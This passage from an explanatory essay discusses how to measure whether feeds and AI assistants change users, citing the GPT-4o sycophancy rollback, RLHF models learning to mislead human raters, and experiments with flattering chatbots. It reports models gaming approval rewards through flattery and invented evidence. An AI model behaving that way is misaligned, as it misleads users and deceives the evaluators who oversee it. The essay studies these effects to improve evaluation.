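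Gauthier and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by another group, which used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's feed. Moving these posts affected hostility between the parties, although X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on it. That hostility is therefore manipulable in Farquhar and colleagues' terms, and a null result for one algorithm doesn't guarantee that the next will have no effect.

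### How large a study has to be

A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is about 1,100 people per group for the 0.12 s.d. found on X, and about 18,000 for 0.03 s.d. Measuring people's attitudes beforehand reduces these numbers, because researchers can then subtract much of the initial variation between people.

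An average can hide severe effects on a few people. If a recommender shifts 2 per cent of its users by a full standard deviation and does not affect the rest, the average effect is 0.02 s.d., well inside the range that the Facebook experiment could not rule out. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to exploit a minority of exactly this size, so the possibility is worth testing for.

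Testing subgroups is the obvious response, but it requires large samples. To detect an effect of 0.12 s.d. within a group that makes up 2 per cent of users, a study that recruits from all users would need about 55,000 people in each arm. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 subgroup comparisons, and about 14 of them would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance alone. None were still significant after the researchers corrected for this.

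An evaluator can also count how many people changed a lot. If 5 per cent of the treated group and 3 per cent of the comparison group move by more than one standard deviation, the system may be affecting a minority that nobody defined in advance. About 1,500 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. The method finds only large changes, and the evaluator would still have to work out who was affected.

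Volunteers may not include the people most at risk. Another of the Meta experiments removed reshared posts from the feed. According to Iyer, it was advertised to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 1.3 per cent of them consented. Weighting the results can correct for age or political leaning, but not for a vulnerability that nobody recorded.

### User feedback in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

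That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update included newer data, changes to memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

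This is good evidence that a real company put gameable feedback into a reward and got more flattery, but weaker evidence of how much the feedback contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says only that each change "may have played a part", and reports no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and kept everything else. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the problem may have come from a combination. To learn how the three changes interact, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight possible combinations.

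The release process shows how a company can collect favourable data about a system that is gaming its feedback. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, but thumbs-up ratings were also part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to earn them by flattery would do well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

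Neither account reports what happened to users' beliefs or wishes. Users may have rated the model favourably because they enjoyed being agreed with, which requires no change in them. To find out whether the model also changed people, OpenAI would have had to ask the users in its trial about something other than the model, such as how sure they were of a decision they had discussed with it.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow poor model behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good, and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help if people come to regret being flattered, but not if they grow used to flattery and are still satisfied with it a year later.

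### People who judge or use flattering assistants

Experiments have tested parts of this process with human raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) trained models to earn human approval on a reading task and a programming task, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at answering correctly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and by 18 on the programming task. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to check.

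Those models are now old, and the size of the effect may be quite different today. The design is still useful because it addresses all three questions. The study found that people came to hold more false beliefs about the answers, that these beliefs raised approval, and that the behaviour appeared after training on a reward meant to represent approval. But such a study needs tasks with known correct answers, which most conversations about someone's life don't have.

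*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 people, comparing assistants that differed in how readily they agreed. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who talked to a flattering assistant became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

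In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for political opinions. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

These experiments answer the first question more clearly than the feed studies do, at least for the short term. A conversation about the user's own quarrel is more direct than a few extra posts in a feed, so a larger immediate effect is plausible. But how someone feels about a quarrel ten minutes after a conversation may not predict what they do the following week.

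They also show that flattery earns better ratings and makes people more willing to return, both of which a company would probably reward. This does not yet establish a gain from *changing* the user, because people may give a high rating just for hearing agreement. A tester could separate the two by having both groups rate the same new, honest answer after their conversations. If the flattered group rated it lower, the change in them would be affecting the score.

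The researchers decided which assistants would flatter, so the experiments don't show which behaviors training selects for. Evidence about that has to come from studies like Wen and colleagues', from simulations, or from companies that publish what happened when they removed a reward signal.

### What an evaluator should record

Many important effects would develop over months of use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer may be kind and plausible, yet together they may make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. A reviewer who checks the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

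The evaluator needs to record the person's state before and after use. Clicks and ratings are poor substitutes because they are part of the system's score. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, recommends distinguishing between behaviour, preferences and values. Someone may watch clips until one in the morning, want another clip at that moment, and still wish they had gone to bed at eleven. A viewing log shows only the first of these, so the evaluator has to ask about the other two, preferably when the person isn't using the product.

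Studies need a **comparison group** because people also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. As Li and colleagues point out, if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. The comparison also determines which effect the study measures. Comparing a flattering assistant with an honest one measures the effect of flattery, while comparing it with no assistant measures the effect of the whole product.

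**Delayed follow-up** shows whether a change lasts. Nyhan and colleagues took their final measurements while the altered feed was still running, and Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to keep their assigned feed until they had completed the last survey. Neither design can show what remains after the treatment ends. A company that wants to know whether an effect is strong enough to reward its system needs to measure how long it lasts, because an effect that fades in a day produces far less reward than one that lasts a year. The harm to the person also depends on how long the effect lasts.

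Researchers should report results separately for **vulnerable subgroups**, and choose the groups and tests before collecting the data. For an AI assistant, these groups might include people who are lonely, very young or already unsure what is real. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse for others and little difference for the rest. The study did not establish that social media caused these differences, but an average across the sample would describe hardly any of the adolescents in it.

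Finally, the evaluator should ask **how people view the change afterward**, since a change is not necessarily harmful. Studies of AI companions, for example, have reported short-term reductions in loneliness, which most users would presumably welcome. One method is to show people their answers from the beginning of the study, tell them how the system may have influenced them, and ask whether they are glad of the difference. Because the change itself may have affected that judgment, it helps to also ask at the start which changes they hope for and which they would object to, and to report both answers if they conflict. Asking about life satisfaction is not a substitute, because people can be as content as before and still object to how a feed changed their politics.

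### What outsiders cannot measure

Russell told the US Senate that researchers could not run large experiments on social media because companies were secretive. The X study shows that outsiders can now answer the first question on a platform that lets users choose their feed. They can pay people to switch feeds, survey them, and install software that records what appears on their screens. They still mostly can't answer the other two questions.

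| What to measure | Company | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| State before and after | Surveys of users, including new ones at sign-up | Surveys of recruited volunteers |
| Comparison group | Random assignment of any feature | Only settings that users can change, browser extensions or a copy of the product |
| What each person saw | Complete logs | Recordings from people who install software |
| Lasting effects | Follow-up through the account | Follow-up with people who agree to further surveys |
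| Small subgroups | Very large samples | Usually too few people |
| Later view of the change | Surveys | Surveys, with less reason for people to please the company |
| Effect on the system's score | Available if the company keeps its training records | Not available without the company's help |
| What training selected | New versions trained without the suspected reward | Only for open models or small copies |

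Outside researchers face large limits in practice. Gauthier and colleagues had recordings of the feed from only 599 people at the end of their study, and mostly had to rely on participants' word that they had kept to their assigned setting. A platform can also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Even a perfect record of what people saw would not include the weights the company gives to clicks, time and ratings, and without those weights nobody can calculate whether a change in the user helped the system meet its objective.

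Working with the company solves some of these problems but gives it influence over which questions are studied, so it can leave out questions about the metric its system optimizes. In the Meta project, the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Iyer reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, considered the research rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

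Outsiders could see GPT-4o's flattery, but they learned about the new reward signal only because OpenAI disclosed it. An outside evaluator should therefore ask a company for two results: how users' later ratings of the same answers differ depending on which version they were randomly assigned, and how the system behaves when the company trains it without user feedback. A company can provide both without publishing anyone's conversations or the model itself.
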